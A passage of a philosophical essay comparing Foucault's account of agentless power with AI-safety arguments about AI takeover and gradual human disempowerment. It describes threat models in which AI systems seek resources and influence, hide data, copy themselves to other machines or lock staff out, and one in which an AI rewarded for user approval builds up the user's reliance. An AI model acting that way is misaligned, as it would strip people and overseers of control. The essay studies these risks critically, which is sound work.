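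It would be different if nobody could change the outcome alone. If 30 rival lenders all use similar scores, one that drops them may attract the borrowers the others refuse, lose money and close. A regulator could still change the rules for all of them, but perhaps not if the lenders can move to another country. Foucault's claim is most useful for patterns like this, which would continue even if the people at the top were replaced. Neither welfare scheme was such a pattern, because a government ran each one and could decide to end it.

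Foucault seems to have hoped that describing anonymous strategies would make it harder for officials to excuse themselves, though critics sometimes worry that it gives them an excuse. Tiisala quotes him as saying that making power relations visible means trying to restore them to "the hands of those who exercise them". Someone who learns what a pattern does can no longer take part in it innocently. The managers who read Palmen's memo in 2017 learned this about their own work, but they kept the memo inside the tax authority, and parliament and the public did not see it until 2020.

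## Can agentless power describe humans losing control to AI systems?

Ministers and judges could have ended the Australian and Dutch welfare scandals years earlier, because people still made the important decisions. Some AI researchers worry about a future in which people can no longer stop something harmful. This could happen if AI systems seized power, or if companies and governments handed tasks over to them one by one until society no longer depended on people. Foucault's idea of a strategy without a strategist does little to explain a seizure of power. It describes the gradual handover better, though still imperfectly.

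### Seizure and handover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual case for expecting an AI takeover. Some AI systems will probably choose their actions to reach a goal. Money, computing power and political influence help with almost any goal, so such systems may try to get as much of them as they can. They might succeed if they are more capable than people, outnumber them and already run much of the economy and the armed forces. Developers also don't know how to make sure the systems' goals include concern for people. Bales considers this case far from decisive. If it is right, though, the AI systems would be in charge at the end, so somebody would still hold power.

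In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that catastrophe probably wouldn't come from a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise, and described two other ways it could happen. First, machine learning makes organizations better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force using AI to reduce recorded burglaries, for instance, might end up making burglaries harder to report. Second, training can produce what Christiano calls greedy patterns, which try to expand their own influence. These may come to dominate a system and make it break down suddenly. The two are compatible, since a society that has already handed much of its control to AI is less able to resist.

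Two years later Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described futures in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that doesn't depend much on which agents carry out which parts of it. Wars and economies are obvious examples. In his "production web", automated companies trade with one another until they can make everything they need without human workers or customers. If one company pulled out, another would take its place.

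Each company would still have owners, though, and if the machines did what the owners wanted, it isn't clear why they would poison the water the owners drink. Critch's answer is competition. Suppose ten factories share a river. Every owner would like the river to be clean, but an owner who alone pays for a filter loses customers to the other nine and still has a dirty river. People have solved many problems of this kind by passing laws, so the story also depends on something preventing them from doing so again.

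### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain how humans could lose control to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, though not always and not always fairly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work, thought and cooperation. They suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it. AI that replaced people's work would weaken both kinds of influence. Institutions could then drift away from what people want, and people would be less and less able to push back.

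The argument is clearest for the economy. Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. A woman can buy a cup of coffee because she earns money and because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas wanted to earn it too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could eventually do almost all cognitive work, including any new jobs it creates. A firm that required a person to approve every decision would then be slower than its rivals and might fail.

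Expectations could speed this up. If a translator's job seems likely to disappear, students won't spend years training for it and employers won't pay them to. Skilled translators then become scarce, which gives employers another reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or state payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

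Culture has depended on people in a different way: harmful ideas have often spread, but those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch. As an early sign, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is a feedback loop between models and their users, but it is weak evidence of a culture that no longer needs people, because people spread Sydney's conversations.

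Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less answerable to its citizens. Suppose a government collects €60 billion a year in taxes on wages and €40 billion from companies. A general strike would threaten at least 60 per cent of its revenue. Suppose that after automation, taxes on wages bring in €10 billion and companies pay €190 billion. The government's revenue has doubled, so it could treat everyone generously, but a general strike would now threaten only about 5 per cent of it. Automated security forces would remove another check on rulers, who now have to allow for the fact that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives.

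Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from changes in the economy moves the problem instead of solving it. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government for their living while it depends less on them. The companies could also use their profits to influence the government, as tobacco companies did for decades. Since officials, managers and customers all have reasons to use AI, the same pressure acts on every institution at once. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence for good, and perhaps die out, without any AI system trying to take power. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

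The weakest step is the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them appallingly. Dependence seems to protect people only if they can withhold what others need from them, which takes unions, votes or at least somewhere else to go. Institutions also treat some people well without needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although it was already one and still relies on its workers. These cases suggest that laws and habits can outlast the need that produced them. They don't show for how long, and none of them involves a country that could do without nearly all of its people.

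### A power that the law can't reach

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch compares AI with Foucault's governmentality. He reads the 1978 lecture as describing a new kind of power that worked through tactics more than laws. States came to rely on this power, although they were not its source and could not control it. Veitch thinks something similar is happening with AI. Governments adopt it because its makers promise efficiency and growth, and then find that it has become part of how they carry out their basic functions. His example is the data company Palantir, whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

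Veitch uses "a-legality" to mean that the law can't classify something as either legal or illegal. Suppose a company copies thousands of novels from the internet to train a model. The company and the novelists may disagree about whether this is lawful, but a court can decide. Veitch thinks the trained model's own later inferences and actions are different, because they aren't the acts of any legal person and no penalty can deter the model. He expects authoritarian governments to have the same trouble, since they can't imprison an AI agent as they would a dissident, or count on its loyalty to the party. He also doubts that lawmakers will use the powers they have, and points out that the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

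The parallel with Foucault is looser than Veitch suggests. In the same lecture, Foucault also argued that the state survived because the tactics of government let it keep redefining what fell within its competence. Governmentality changed what states did without displacing them. A government that runs its tax office with AI might likewise become stronger, at least for a while.

Veitch's legal argument also has a gap. He says applying the law to an autonomous AI system is like reading a criminal statute to a horse, but a court can hold the horse's owner liable for the damage it does. The EU Court of Justice did something similar when it treated the automated score produced by SCHUFA, a credit bureau, as a decision the bureau had to answer for. Veitch is more persuasive about AI agents that run on decentralized computer networks and control their own funds, because a court may have no owner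 to hold liable if no identifiable company operates them.

### What Foucault's account explains

Kulveit and colleagues don't cite Foucault, and their conclusions don't depend on comparing his strategies with their argument or with Critch's processes. The comparison is an interpretation, but a fairly natural one. A manager wants lower costs, a minister wants shorter queues, and a lonely man wants someone to talk to at night. None of them wants people to lose control of society, but each gives AI a little more to do. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the danger to "individuals and institutions following their local incentives", which is close to Foucault's view that people choose their own tactics without anyone designing the overall strategy.

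*Gradual Disempowerment* supplies the link between tactics and strategy that Charles Taylor found missing in Foucault. That link is selection through competition, because managers and ministers who refuse to delegate to AI systems lose ground to those who do. An investigator can check whether this happens in a given industry.

Accountability would be weak, as in the Dutch benefits scandal, because each party could blame others. A bank that lets AI decide on loans can blame pressure from its rivals, the rivals can blame the bank, and the regulator can warn that stricter rules would drive business abroad. Each excuse may be partly true. The Dutch courts or parliament could change the outcome alone, but a single bank or regulator might not be able to.

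### Where the comparison breaks down

The institutions Foucault studied needed something from the people they governed. The École Militaire needed officers, the employers of Mulhouse needed workers who stayed put, and states wanted large and healthy populations. Foucault also defined power as acting on the actions of people who could do otherwise. An institution that no longer cares what people do has no reason to train, examine or guide them, and its treatment of them would be better described as neglect than as power.

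During the transition people would still be acting, so his definition would still apply. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this stage with an AI system that can only give advice. Someone asks it for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she can't work out the route without it. If *r* is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, then after each exchange

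new r = (1 − d) × r + c × (1 − r)

Here *c* is how strongly the message builds reliance and *d* is how fast reliance fades. If her reliance starts at 10 per cent, with *c* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.02, it rises to 18.8 per cent after one exchange and 26.5 per cent after two, and eventually levels off at about 83 per cent.

Oberman assumes that the AI can recommend anything the user might have done without its advice. He then proves that, as her reliance grows, the results she can guarantee whatever the AI says can only stay the same or get worse. If the developers reward the AI for her approval at each exchange, the AI gets more reward by building up her reliance once the relationship is long enough. In one worked example, the AI's best policy builds up reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

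This is power in Foucault's sense because she can ignore any single piece of advice. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, for instance by guessing that an odd detour means traffic ahead. It is also mathematical, so it doesn't show how quickly real people come to rely on a chatbot. In the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, only a tiny share of users seemed to hand over their judgement.

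The phrase "losing control" also implies that people once had it. Foucault denied that anyone had ever directed the whole network of power in a society, so he would have asked who was losing what. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on people having had influence, not control. Nurses have never run the health service, but they have influence because managers know they can strike. They would lose that influence if hospitals could run without them. Foucault's account allows for this kind of loss, so his objection applies more to the phrase "losing control" than to the argument.

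A permanent loss of control is harder to fit into Foucault's theory. It would count as domination as he used the term in his late work, but many of his examples of resistance worked because somebody needed the people who resisted. Desertion hurt an eighteenth-century army because the army needed soldiers. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Christiano imagined a collective system of AI workers much more powerful than humans. He said people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system that didn't want them undone.

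Foucault would call that outcome domination, but his histories give little idea of how a power relation could become permanently fixed. He might well also have distrusted the prediction. A belief that nobody can stop AI could easily become what Freyenhagen calls an effect of domination, and discourage people from trying while they still can.

Finally, AI agents may have aims of their own. Bentham's tower and Rotterdam's decision trees had none, so Foucault's account of power exercised through buildings and records doesn't cover instruments that do. Still, an agent that pursues a higher test score has a local aim, like a foreman who wants punctual workers. A million such agents could produce a pattern that none of them intended. They would be seizing control, rather than being handed it, only if they aimed at control itself and cooperated to get it.

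### Who would still be in control?

Bales warns against assuming that if AI gains power, people must lose it. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is necessarily worse off in that respect. But power can also mean the ability to do things, and several parties can gain that at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain years in which to do as they like. The usual argument for an AI takeover rests on the prediction that AI systems will seek the ability to do things, so it needs more premises to show that people will end up with less of it.

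Bales distinguishes between domination, in which AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people can't build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which people have no influence on where civilization goes. He takes "domination" from the philosophers Amy Allen and Philip Pettit, so its meaning differs slightly from Foucault's. The three can occur separately. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to people, people would be largely disenfranchised but could still live well. Incapacitation becomes likely mainly if some AI systems have goals so large that no amount of land or energy is enough.

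He also thinks that AI systems would dominate people only within a fairly narrow range of power, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". They would have to be strong enough to control people, yet weak enough to need human labour or fear human resistance. Systems well above this range would have little reason to give people orders, and even systems within it might gain more from trade than from force.

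Bales sets aside the gradual route, but his point about labour is relevant to it. He argues that AI that doesn't need human labour has less reason to dominate people, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same development removes people's protection. Both can be right, since AI-run companies could leave people alone and still buy up the farmland. Bales himself says that AI systems could incapacitate people by taking resources, without forcing anyone to do anything.

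Other critics deny that AI is escaping control. In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) draw on critical theory, which looks for the social power behind apparently neutral technology. They argue that people can still control AI, and that the danger comes from controllers whose motives may conflict with the public interest. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) likewise complain that people who warn of runaway AI tend to ignore its owners. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the economic and material conditions AI depends on, such as who owns the infrastructure.

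That finding applies better to the literature on takeover than to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, before that paper appeared, and left out blog posts such as Christiano's and Critch's. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses taxes, lobbying and competition throughout. It also cites an argument by Millidge that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting power. England's landed aristocracy, for example, was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Since the entrepreneurs were also people, the example doesn't show that the owners of AI companies would lose control to machines.

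Many experts take concentrated ownership seriously. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). On average, those who rated the concentration of power gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and 11 per cent if they took practical precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far short of human extinction. The experts were rating the risk that some groups gain power at others' expense, which is closer to Hipólito and Podosky's worry than to a society that nobody runs.

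In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the debate lacks a definition of control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it is always relative to someone and to some level of goal. Suppose a supermarket chain lets AI run its warehouses. The directors may get more of what they want and the warehouse staff less, while shoppers notice nothing until a fault empties the shelves. All three groups have then lost some control over the food supply, though no AI system has gained any.

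Foucault would probably have welcomed the question of which people lose control and over what, but asking it doesn't rule out a general loss. If neither the directors nor the government could still get the warehouses to do what they wanted, everyone would have lost control of them.

### What is already being handed over?

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues thought that people had delegated only a small part of economic decision-making to software, which recommended products, traded stocks or planned deliveries. Lawyers were also using AI to draft contracts and analyse documents. To find out whether people are losing influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity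 of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

A rise in these figures would be evidence that institutions needed people less, but much weaker evidence that people had lost control. Suppose a research director lets AI lead a quarter of her laboratory's work. If she still picks the projects and can stop them, she may get more of what she wants than before. An investigator would also need to know how often she overrules the AI, and whether the laboratory could still do the research without it.

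Some of the handover may also be deliberate. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI companies that have a financial reason to resist regulation, and people who want romantic relationships with AI and so try to reduce the stigma around them. These people know what they are promoting, even if they don't intend its wider effects.

A parliament could openly vote to let AI set taxes or sentence offenders. It would be misleading to call that result agentless, because the legislators would have chosen it. A company may also choose to delegate decisions to AI, but do so because it expects to lose customers otherwise. One way to test whether competition is driving the choice is to see whether the company would delegate less if its rivals agreed to do the same.

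### Telling the two pictures apart

A seizure of control by AI systems and a gradual handover to them could look much the same by the end. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says he pictures the most likely risks arising in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. In that world, people would have handed over a good deal to AI systems before any takeover. The two should be easier to tell apart earlier, when somebody tries to take a task back.

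Suppose a port authority tells its staff to resume planning where ships will dock, after AI has done it for ten years. If the AI systems hide data, copy themselves to other machines or lock the staff out, they are trying to seize power. The systems might instead hand everything over as instructed, only for the staff to find that nobody remembers how to do the job. If costs then double, shipping lines move to another port and the authority gives the work back to AI, that would be evidence of gradual disempowerment.

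The authority could also replace the AI with a model that reliably follows instructions. This should end an attempt by the AI to seize control, but it would change very little if the pressure came from competing ports. If the staff can easily take over again, the authority has delegated the work without losing control of it.
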